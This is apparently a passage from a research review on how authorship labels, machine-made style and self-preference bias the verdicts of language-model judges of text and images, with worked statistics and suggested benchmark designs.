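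The design needs no measure of quality, because quality is the same in both conditions. A simple model shows how it cancels. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks the model's artefact, and suppose that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = q + b\,x$$

Here $q$ is the judge's reaction to the two artefacts themselves, including their real quality, their length and polish, and any faults the judge overlooks. The variable $x$ represents the labels. It is +1 when the model's artefact carries the human label, −1 when it carries the AI label and 0 when there are no labels. Swapping the labels changes the left-hand side from $q - b$ to $q + b$, a difference of $2b$ for any $q$.

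The span in percentage points still depends on $q$. Suppose the human label doubles the odds that the model's artefact wins and the AI label halves them. If the two artefacts are evenly matched, the model's artefact wins 33% of the time under the AI label and 67% under the human label, a span of 33 points. If it would win 95% of the time without labels, the same labels only move its win rate between about 90% and 97%. So a set with many close pairs gives a larger span than a set with clear winners, even for the same judge.

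### Thirteen judges and a story about a bus

Haverals and Martin first posted their study in 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of those styles. People and models then chose the version that better matched the style. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4".

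This table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judges chose the AI-generated version:

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
| 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| 14 models judging texts by all 14 | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 | 25.8 |

All 13 models favoured the human label, each more strongly than the people did as a group. The full span overstates the effect labels would have on a benchmark, because nobody runs one with false labels. The relevant change is from no labels to true ones, which cut the rate at which the models chose GPT-4's text from 49.4% to 29.8%, even though the text was the same.

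The original labels set a celebrated author against a product name, so prestige might explain the result. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment on the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. Both versions gave effects of comparable size, so the distinction between a human and an AI author seems to be enough to change the verdict.

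The table's last row comes from a second study, which tested whether the effect was specific to GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote in all 30 styles and judged the texts of all 14, for 17,596 verdicts. The span for a single combination of judge and writer ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points. The average is not noise, but the extremes probably are in part, because each combination covers only 30 styles.

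One of the styles is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 verdicts under the AI label and in 23 of 36 under the human label. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under the AI label (12 of 31). The samples are small, but they suggest that a label can sway a model's verdict even on a rule that a reader can check by looking for a letter.

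Haverals and Martin conclude that the models were 2.5 times as susceptible to labels as people. That ratio may not hold for other tasks. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, ran the same three conditions with online workers, who compared human and AI versions of rephrased paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive essays. The workers' spans were 32 to 37 points, about as large as the models' span in the Queneau experiment.

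Haverals and Martin suggest that models mark down work attributed to AI because training on human preferences teaches them to defer to people, and because the text they learn from often mentions AI alongside criticism. Haverals and Martin did not test either explanation.

### Labels on work that people wrote

Researchers can also test the effect of a label without any AI-generated work. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The prompt attributed one text in each pair to a human author and the other to a large language model. The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

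The paper measures the verdict shift rate, which is the same as the label span. When the prompt attributed the first story to a person and the second to a model, GPT-4o chose the first story in 78 of 100 pairs. When the attributions were swapped, it chose the first story in 62. The verdict shift rate is the difference, 0.78 − 0.62 = 0.16, or 16 points. GPT-4o chose the first story more often in both conditions, perhaps because it came first, and the subtraction also removes that effect.

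| Judge and material | First text labelled human (%) | First text labelled AI (%) | Verdict shift rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stories | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 83 | 61 | 22 |
| GPT-4o, answers | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 56 | 50 | 6 |

The evidence is much stronger for stories than for answers. Even if GPT-4o's 4-point shift came from exactly four changed verdicts, all in favour of the human label, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

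The measure's name is a little misleading. Marioriyad and colleagues define it as the proportion of verdicts that flip but compute a net difference, in which flips in opposite directions cancel. A shift of 16 points could come from 16 flips towards the human label and none away, or from as many as 38 towards it and 22 away.

Haverals and Martin report both quantities in their second study. Swapping the labels flipped 32.5% of verdicts, with a net change of 25.8 points towards the human label. Roughly 29 verdicts in 100 therefore moved towards that label and 3 moved away. A builder should also report both, because the net change biases a win rate, while the total flipped shows how many individual verdicts depend on the label (or on chance, if the judge is inconsistent).

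GPT-4o also reacted to labels that had nothing to do with AI. Attributing an answer to a human expert instead of an unknown source shifted its verdicts by 18 points. Dating the answer 2025 instead of 1950 shifted them by 30 points, more than any label about the author. An audit that removes authors' names but leaves dates in the prompt may miss the stronger cue.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also isolates the label, using pairs of summaries from the same language model but attributing one to a language model and the other to traditional machine learning. With the standard prompt, adding these labels shifted 29% to 51% of verdicts, depending on the judge, towards the summary with the more favourable label. The judges were open models such as Gemma and Mistral. Because neither label mentions a person, the result is better evidence of sensitivity to labels than of a preference for human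 work.

Designs that use only human-made or only AI-generated items isolate the label's effect, but they cannot show how that effect combines with real differences between human and generated work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments on human viewers, most of which use only human-made items.

### The judges' reasons leave out the label

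In *The Silent Judge*, the judges gave a short reason with every verdict. Across all datasets, judges and labels, they never mentioned the label in these reasons and instead cited clarity, fluency or completeness. The "silent" in the title refers to this omission.

The output format makes this less surprising. The judge had to state its choice before its reason, so the reason could not have guided the choice. The models Haverals and Martin tested also chose before they explained, and their explanations followed the labels closely. When Claude Sonnet 4 compared two science-fiction versions of the bus story, it counted Queneau's invented word "astrohelicoptering" as a sign of imagination under the true labels and as a distraction when the labels were swapped.

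Haverals and Martin measured how common such reversals were by having three language models code 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one judge discussed the same two texts, once under true labels and once under swapped labels. The researchers had first checked the coding scheme on a sample with two human coders. At least one argument changed sides in 96% of the pairs where the verdict flipped and in about 1% of those where it stayed the same. Arguments about following a formal rule changed sides in 30% of the pairs that contained them, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

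Swapping the labels and counting the verdicts that change would reveal the bias. An auditor who read only one set of these explanations would find sensible remarks about the text and no sign of bias.

### Six filenames and three current judges

In *Same Text, Different Filename* (November 2026), Sergey Popov of Cardiff University tested newer judges than those experiments did and used a much less prominent label. He used four of his own texts, including an overview of junior chess in Wales and a sample answer to an exam question. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each scored the texts one at a time for quality of writing, from 0 to 10 with one decimal place and no explanation.

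For each text, only the filename varied. It was either a plain "Document.md" or a version that named Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. Each judge marked every combination of text and filename 152 times, which gave 10,944 marks in all.

Popov's main comparison is between the marks given under the three AI filenames and the average mark under the plain filename and Sergey's. On average, an AI filename raised the mark by 0.123 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and lowered it by 0.092 for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.203 for Gemini 4 Argon.

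Claude's positive figure looks like a preference for AI authors, but it comes from the plain filename. Popov's other comparisons contain enough information to separate the two baselines. The first three columns of figures below are worked out from them, and the last comes from a second study:

| Judge | Person's name vs plain filename | AI name vs plain filename | AI name vs person's name | AI name vs person's name, 90 AI-written texts |
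|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.22 | +0.25 | +0.03 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.06 | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.13 |

Claude gave a file higher marks when it had any name on it, and whether the name was a person's or a model's made little difference. To test whether "human" scores higher than "AI", it is therefore better to compare those two labels directly than to compare each with an unlabeled file, because omitting the label can itself affect the score.

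For the second study, three models wrote 90 texts from 30 briefs. The same three judges each marked every text 12 times under each of eight filenames, giving 25,920 marks. This time all three gave texts lower marks under AI names than under people's names. GPT and Gemini did so on all 30 briefs, and Claude on 26. These results are firmer than those from four texts by one author, and they agree with the older experiments on the direction of the bias.

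The effect on a single text could be much larger than the average. When the filename named Claude instead of a rival model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked one of Popov's own texts 0.75 points higher and another 0.56 points lower. Across all six filenames, its average marks for one text differed by up to 0.85 points, although its averages for the best and worst texts were only 1.9 points apart. Such effects may partly cancel in a win rate over hundreds of items, but they matter more on a small benchmark or when somebody acts on a single verdict.

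The way the judge receives the label may also matter. The service Popov used strips filenames from uploaded files, so he put the filename in the prompt. There, naming Claude in the filename raised the mark Claude gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small check where Claude read uploaded files through a tool, the file named after Claude scored lower than the plain one (4.49 against 4.77). The check covers one text and one judge, and the surrounding software also differed, but it is a good reason to test the judge in the setup the benchmark will use.

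### An explicit statement gives a larger effect

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested a more explicit label than Popov's. The machine-learning conference ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI, and the study replaced only that statement in 150 papers submitted to the conference. Six AI reviewers, including two of Popov's judges, then rated the papers on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of two, for 23,652 reviews in total.

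In the baseline condition, reviewers were told that the work had used no generative AI. No reviewer's ratings differed significantly from baseline when told that AI had helped with the writing, code or research. Every reviewer gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

The size of the penalty sometimes depended on how the researchers asked for the rating. The 4.12-point penalty came from Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave only a rating, and it fell to 0.51 points when the model wrote a review first. For the two judges that Popov also used, the penalty without a written review was 0.37 points (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 0.52 points (Gemini 4 Argon), larger than the filename effects in either of his studies.

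Leysen and colleagues consider the objection that a reviewer may have good reason to doubt experiments run by an AI. They reply that a doubtful reviewer should examine the evidence, and that lowering the rating without checking is a bias. The objection is partly valid for research papers, because much of what determines their quality, such as whether the code ran as described, can't be checked from the text. It is weaker for a diagram, which the judge can check in full against its source text.

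### Why the effects differ

| | Haverals and Martin | Marioriyad and colleagues | *Same Text, Different Filename* | Leysen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Match a literary style | Pick the better answer or story | Mark the quality of writing | Review a research paper |
| **Label** | Stated beside each text | A sentence about each text | A name in the filename | A statement inside the paper |
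| **Judges** | 2023–2025 models | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three 2026 models | Six reviewers, including two of Popov's three |
| **Format** | Choice between two | Choice between two | One mark, 0–10 | One rating, 0–10 |
| **Cost of the AI label** | 26–34 points of win rate | 4–22 points of win rate | From −0.03 to 0.22 marks | 0.22–4.12 rating points for an "AI author" |

The evidence is mixed on the simplest explanation for Popov's small effects, which is that labels influence newer models less. The Queneau experiment gives it some support, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest judges, had by far the largest bias. But Leysen and colleagues found the opposite pattern. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, Gemini 4 Argon lowered its ratings by 0.48 points, while the older Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change.

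A filename is also a weaker label than a sentence about authorship, since it could mean that ChatGPT wrote the document, edited it or only exported it. The same two judges penalized an explicit "AI author" more heavily, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the task, rating scale and baseline also changed.

The effect of a stated author is hard to compare between studies that use side-by-side choices and those that use rating scales. When judges must choose between a work labeled "human" and one labeled "AI", a slight preference for one label can decide a close contest. On a ten-point scale, the same preference may change the score by only a tenth of a point.

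A penalty of 0.22 points out of ten is not necessarily a small bias, as a rough calculation shows. Gemini 4 Argon's repeated marks for the same text and filename mostly fall within half a point of their average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26. Suppose a benchmark had it mark two equally good texts once each and counted the higher mark as a win. If the marks follow a bell curve, the penalty would let the text with a person's name win about 72% of the time. Exchanging the names would then give a label span of roughly 45 points, more than in the Queneau experiment. The span would be smaller for texts that clearly differ in quality.

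Leysen and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simulated conference that accepted the best-rated 27.4% of papers. One of their reviewers, Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating. The statement about an AI agent lowered Jev's expected rating (the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities) by 0.44 points, but lowered its most likely rating by only 0.11. If the conference ranked papers by expected rating, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 77 percentage points higher with the disclosure than with re-reviewing alone. If it ranked them by most likely rating, the share was 13 points higher.

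Current judges may also discount a label that conflicts with the text. Frontier models now recognise most machine-written prose, so a text by Popov labelled "ChatGPT" might not look like ChatGPT's work to them. This is speculation, and his second study doesn't clearly support it, because AI names still lowered the marks of texts that models had actually written.

Each of these studies changes more than one factor at a time, so they cannot show which explanation is right. A direct test would give current judges the Queneau pairs twice, first with the original labels and then with the labels moved into filenames. Haverals and Martin have published their code and the AI-generated texts, so the experiment would take little work. Until someone runs it, it isn't safe for a builder to assume that a new judge ignores labels.

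### Code and diagrams

Most of the evidence about code comes from studies of related questions. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked judges whether a program was correct, then added a comment implying that its author was a beginner. Depending on the programming language, GPT-4o became 4 to 6 points less likely to accept correct programs and 4 to 8 points more likely to reject faulty ones. The comment led it to reject more programs overall but did not make it better at distinguishing correct programs from faulty ones.

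In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) attributed one of two candidates to a "well-known model" and the other to an anonymised system. On code writing and repair tasks, the attribution changed the accuracy of one small judge, Qwen3-4B, by at most about 3 points. When the judge chose between unit tests, its accuracy fell by 15 points if the correct test was attributed to the well-known model, so that attribution seems to have made it less likely to choose a test. Neither study compares a human label with an AI one.

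In some experiments on human reviewers, saying that AI was involved had no detectable effect on the verdict. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code under different labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, but engineers rated code higher when it was attributed to a "Principal" engineer than to a junior one. Almost all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers who had not adopted AI penalised its use. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes another experiment, in which human and AI labels had no statistically supported effect on whether 385 developers accepted a code revision.

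The available experiments on pictures used human viewers. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites evidence that people lower their rating of an artwork when they learn that AI made it, even if they had already formed an impression of it without a label. These results, like those from literary prose, provide little evidence of how a vision-language model would treat two labelled diagrams.

To measure the effect, the builder of a diagram benchmark can have the judge compare every pair twice, once with the true labels and once with the labels swapped, keeping the pictures and their order fixed. A third run that repeats the true labels shows how many verdicts change by chance. With 292 pairs, as in PaperBananaBench, and about 30% of verdicts flipping, the label span would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A span near zero would show that the labels do not bias the judge, but the judge might still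 favour one side because of how the diagrams look.

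## Measuring preference when no author is named

Removing the labels does not make a judge blind, because the work itself has a style that the judge may recognise or simply find familiar. The label-swap experiments could ignore this, because the judge's reaction to the two artefacts themselves, $q$, cancelled out. Without labels $q$ is all that remains, and it mixes two things:

$$q = d + s$$

Here $d$ is the real difference in quality between the model's artefact and the person's, and $s$ is whatever the judge adds for machine-made style beyond its value to the intended user. A judge that picks the model's artefact 70% of the time has a $q$ of about 0.85. That value could come entirely from better quality, entirely from a taste for the style, or from a taste strong enough to outweigh worse quality.

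A judge could favour model-written text because it identifies the text as a model's, perhaps its own. It could also favour the text because it is familiar, meaning easy for the judge to predict, without identifying the author. Perplexity measures how hard a passage is for a model to predict. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, and probably for others with similar training. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites a 2024 finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges score low-perplexity text higher whoever wrote it.

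To separate $d$ from $s$, researchers compare the judge with blinded people or with an answer key. If blinded people choose the model's work 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 80% of the time, the extra 20 percentage points count towards $s$. This assumes that the people's choices reflect quality rather than their own taste. Comparing the judge with an answer key, where one exists, doesn't require this assumption.

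### Products, papers and films

The AI-AI bias study, which Laurito and colleagues first posted in 2024, relies on people who were not told the texts' origin. The version published in 2025 added film summaries and had five models both write the texts and choose between them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

The models worked from different material for each kind of text:

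- **109 products.** GPT-4 reduced each seller's description to a list of features, and the models wrote a new description from the title and the list.
- **100 scientific papers.** The models read the paper without its abstract and wrote one of about the same length. Without a length instruction, their abstracts came out two to three times as long as the human ones.
- **250 films.** The models got only the title and the year, so they had to recall the plot.

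The judge then chose between the things described rather than between the descriptions, saying which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. Each pair went to the judge twice, once in each order. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, faced the same choices without knowing which texts came from a model.

This table gives the percentage of choices that went to the model's text:

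| | GPT-4's texts: people | GPT-4's texts: models | GPT-3.5's texts: people | GPT-3.5's texts: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Paper abstracts | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Film summaries | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so only part of the models' preference for those counts as bias. Converting the percentages to odds gives a rough estimate of $s$. The models' odds of choosing GPT-4's text were about 14 times people's odds for products, 2.3 times for abstracts and 1.7 times for films. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, the models' odds were no higher than people's. Because the ratio varies so much, a correction factor estimated on one kind of text can't be applied to another.

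The design probably understates some judges' preferences, because a judge that often picks whichever text comes first looks more neutral than it is. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of its source, and otherwise chooses the AI-generated text 90% of the time. Averaged over both orders, it would choose the AI-generated text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time. GPT-4 showed a similar tendency with films, choosing the first summary in 73% of trials.

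### Were the human raters good enough?

Six raters are a small panel, and a baseline like this can move. Human preference for GPT-4's product descriptions was 28% in the first version of the study and 36% in the second.

A rough calculation shows which results six raters are too few to support. Suppose the rate at which raters choose the model's text has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across raters. The average of six raters then has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. The gaps between models and people for products, 53 and 37 points, are far larger. The 17-point gap for GPT-4's abstracts is borderline, and the remaining gaps fall within the margin. The small number of raters is therefore a serious objection to the results for papers and films, but not to the result for products.

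The effect of the human raters' lack of expertise is harder to assess. Laurito and colleagues argue that people's choices set a plausible upper limit on what the prose legitimately reveals about quality. If GPT-4's wording told a reader something true about a product, human readers should notice it too. They conceded in the first version of their paper that models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice what people miss. This seems unlikely for products, since both texts described the same item and neither could make it a better buy. Expertise could matter more for abstracts. A specialist might spot an overstated finding that a research assistant would miss, or might value a precise account of the method, so more expert raters could raise or lower the human preference figure.

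Another possibility is that the human writing was weak. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer that experts typically wrote the product descriptions and abstracts, since online sellers often hire professionals and researchers work hard on their abstracts. That is a fair defence of the texts, but it doesn't address the small size of the panel.

The gap could instead exaggerate the models' bias. If the research assistants recognised GPT-4's sales prose and disliked it for that reason, their 36% is lower than the descriptions deserved. Asking raters to guess the source after they choose would help to detect this.

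### Newer judges and other tasks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, found a similar preference in nine more recent but mostly small models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The models compared human-written summaries of articles with generated ones. To keep length from affecting the choices, the researchers used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the generators for 100 words. They counted a choice only if the judge made it in both presentation orders, and otherwise recorded a tie.

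The judges gave more than 94,000 verdicts, and each of them rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge favoured the generated summary more strongly when its wording overlapped less with the human one. When the two summaries shared many phrases, ties were more common and the summaries' position had more effect on the verdict.

The judges showed this preference even for summaries by a model with only one billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to write better summaries than people, but the study had no blinded raters to rule this out. Low overlap doesn't isolate style either, because two summaries that share little wording may also differ in which facts they include.

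Xu, Li and Jiang studied the same kind of preference in hiring, where applicants use models to polish their résumés and employers use models to screen them. In simulations covering 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

These results make it unlikely that the preference was limited to GPT-4 and other models of its time. They do not show how large it is in the strongest models of late 2026. Measuring that would require the original choices, a current judge and a larger blinded panel.

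### A shared taste for model-written text

In the hiring simulations, the same model wrote and judged the text, so it is unclear whether a judge favours its own text or any model's text. A benchmark builder could solve the problem by using a judge from a different company only if judges favour their own text in particular.

Żatuchin used the AI-AI bias data to find out. Because the same five models wrote and judged, each kind of text gives a five-by-five grid. A cell holds the share of trials in which judge $j$ chose writer $i$'s text over the human one, written $y_{ij}$. Żatuchin fitted

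$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is how much all judges like writer $i$'s text, $b_j$ is how much judge $j$ leans towards model-written text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The term $\gamma$ applies only when a model judges its own text. In a complete grid, it equals the average of the five cells on the diagonal minus the average of the other twenty. For products, the averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, so models favoured their own text by only 1.3 points more than they favoured other models' text.

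The difference was −1.0 points for abstracts and +5.4 for films. The pooled difference was +1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the data are consistent with no own-model preference. The analysis would have detected a preference of 5 points 97% of the time, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Any own-model preference these judges had was small compared with their shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which all five chose over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials.

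The order in which the two texts were shown could have hidden a judge's preference for its own text. For Llama 3.1 70B, order decided 72% of the pairs that included its own product descriptions, compared with 26% of the other pairs. This made its measured preference for its own text about 20 points lower than for other models' text. Among the pairs it decided the same way in both orders, its preference for its own text was 2 points higher. The data allow this check for three of the judges, one of them on two kinds of text. On average, order decided pairs about as often when they included the judge's own text as when they did not.

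Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer is relevant to its business. But the counts are public, so anyone can repeat the subtraction. A more important limit is that the analysis re-examines the same models, from 2024 or earlier, and doesn't replicate the result on newer ones.

Choosing a judge from another company can still be worthwhile. Żatuchin cites two 2026 studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points in one and by 6.6 and 11.5 points in the other. But a judge from outside the family may share the general preference for machine-made prose, and that preference is the larger threat in a comparison with human work.

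### Self-preference and self-recognition

Most research on self-preference compares models with one another instead of with people. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed a leading explanation, the self-recognition hypothesis, in which judges favour their own outputs partly because they can recognise them.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, examined the hypothesis using questions with known answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words and gave their reasoning. Each model then judged pairs of answers, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right and the judge made the same choice both times. In a separate run, they asked each judge which answer it had written.

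When a judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it correlated with favouring it (0.63). The hypothesis predicts this, but agreement alone could also produce the correlation. A judge that still believes its wrong answer may pick that answer as the better one because it agrees with it, and then pick it as its own for the same reason.

Mahbub and Feng also compared each model's win rate by its own verdicts with its win rate by the answer key. DeepSeek-V3's win rate was 73% by its own verdicts and 66% by the key. Weaker models underrated themselves, often choosing a competitor's answer when their own was correct.

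A gap of 7 points can hide a larger bias, because errors in the two directions partly cancel. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives a formula for this:

$$\text{bias} = (1-A)\,W - A\,(1-R)$$

Here $A$ is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, $W$ is how often it chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, and $R$ is how often it does so when its answer is better. The first part covers pairs where the judge wrongly chose its own answer, and the second covers pairs where it wrongly rejected it. If DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 95% of the pairs where it was right, then to reach 73% overall it must have done so in about 30% of the pairs where it was wrong.

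Even that 30% would not all be self-preference, since the judge might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests this with a replacement baseline. The researchers took the pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse, replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from another model, and asked the judge again. Only the drop in the judge's probability of choosing the worse answer counts as self-preference.

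The correction greatly reduces measured self-preference on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers about 42.7%, which leaves a difference of 19.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B's figure fell from 35.5% to 0.3 points. The reanalysis also covers three of Mahbub and Feng's five judges on the same reading questions. For two of them, the figure fell below zero, so they favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than their own. For the third, Llama 4 Scout, it fell from 35.3 to 6.5 points.

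Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. About half of the cases remained statistically significant, and the larger Qwen2.5 models were prominent among them. The bias persisted more often in instruction-following, translation and questions about language understanding than in mathematics.

The remaining 10.4% is an average over judges that differ a lot, so the figure for any particular judge may be far from it. The method is also weaker for open-ended work, where other models decided which answers were inferior, because two answers that both lose to the same competitor may still differ in quality.

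### Twenty judges and pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant without an answer key. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday requests from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. To check this method on deliberately chosen hard cases, three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. Their groups agreed with the automated method on 79.8% of pairs.

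They then measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted a baseline taken from pairs of other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had differences close to zero.

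Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general tastes for length or style. But it includes each pair of other models' answers with each answer in turn as the target, so on average it equals half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. It therefore corrects for inconsistent decisions but not for style. If every judge favored LongCat's style, LongCat would too, and its score would be positive even without a particular preference for its own work. A style that most judges disfavor could likewise explain a negative score. Comparing each judge's opinions with other judges' opinions of the same answers, as in Żatuchin's grid, would help separate shared tastes in style from a judge's bias for or against its own work.

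The range of results doesn't support the assumption that every judge overrates work from its own model family. A correction based on that assumption could move scores in the wrong direction, so a builder has to measure self-preference for the particular judge.

### Judges of pictures

Direct evidence that judges favour generated work is much scarcer for images than for text. Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taesiri and colleagues as showing that the bias extends to images. Most of the other evidence concerns abilities and errors that could produce such a bias.

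Some vision-language models can recognise generated pictures without labels. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but also misclassified 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. Young adults correctly classified 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the generated portraits. Other models were heavily biased towards one answer. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly classified 96.2% of the generated portraits but only 31.8% of the photographs, while Llama 4 Maverick classified nearly everything as real.

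Such leanings matter because origin bias depends on who the judge believes made the picture, even if the judge is wrong. A judge that mistakes most human-made pictures for AI work would apply any penalty or bonus for AI to both pictures in many comparisons. Even when a judge correctly recognises a portrait as AI-generated, that doesn't show that the judge would prefer it.

Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *ImagenWorld*, provide the clearest evidence of a different problem. They had three people and one automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate pictures by 14 image generators. The raters used a five-point scale for each of four criteria, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 to 1. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that two raters put the pictures in the same order, and the average difference between the judge's ratings and people's:

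| Criterion | Correlation between people | Correlation between judge and people | Judge's rating minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Coherence of content | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from visual defects | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

On three criteria, the judge agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. It did worse on visual defects, where it was too lenient towards unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts. The difference of 0.06 is about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale.

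Every picture in that test came from a generator, so the leniency is not a preference for AI over human work. But it could favor AI work in a comparison with human-made diagrams, because an illustrator is unlikely to produce garbled lettering. The defects are also most common in the kinds of pictures most like scientific diagrams. People's ratings averaged close to 0.55 for information graphics and screenshots, compared with almost 0.78 for artworks and photorealistic images.

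The direction of such errors depends on the judge and the criterion. *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) compared GPT-4o with three people on 100 AI-edited pictures. GPT-4o gave higher scores than they did for following the instruction (3.43 against 2.84 out of 4) but lower scores for keeping the rest of the picture intact (2.26 against 2.73 out of 3). Gemini 2.5 Flash had been slightly stricter than people about following the prompt. Averaging the criteria into an overall score can hide such errors, so builders should compare the judge with people on each criterion separately.

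Surface features can also matter more to a judge than what a picture shows. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compared two written answers to a question about an image. They tended to choose the answer that sounded more informative, even when the image contradicted it. In a test set where the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy was only about 55%. When judges chose the wrong answer, they could often answer the question correctly if asked directly. Making the answers equally long reduced the bias but left most of it. The study edited text, not pictures, so it only gives reason to suspect that extra labels, icons or panels might raise a diagram's score in the same way. A builder could test this by adding decoration to a diagram without changing its content and checking whether its score rises.

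### How the two biases can cancel

Without labels, judges often favour the model's work, but an explicit AI label usually makes them favour the person's. These findings are compatible because a judge can like a text and still mark it down on learning its source. Style influences judges through what they find fluent, familiar or complete, while a label brings in whatever they associate with "AI-generated". *Same Text, Different Filename* found that even a filename can have this effect.

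One exception to the pattern is the Queneau experiment, where the models chose GPT-4's unlabelled version slightly less often than people did. The pattern may also change as judges improve. GPT-4o could barely tell human from machine prose when asked, so it could favour machine-made style without identifying the text as AI-written. Current models recognise most machine prose. If recognition triggers the same reaction as a label, the style could start to count against machine-made work, though nobody seems to have tested this.

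Suppose that a model's diagrams are exactly as good as the human ones, that the judge's taste for their style doubles their odds of winning, and that true labels halve those odds. The model's win rate, ignoring ties, is then:

| | Judge has no taste for the style | Judge's taste doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|
| **No labels** | 50 | 67 |
| **True labels** | 33 | 50 |

With both biases present, the benchmark score is 50, which happens to be correct. If the builder follows good practice and deletes the labels, the score rises to 67 and becomes less accurate.

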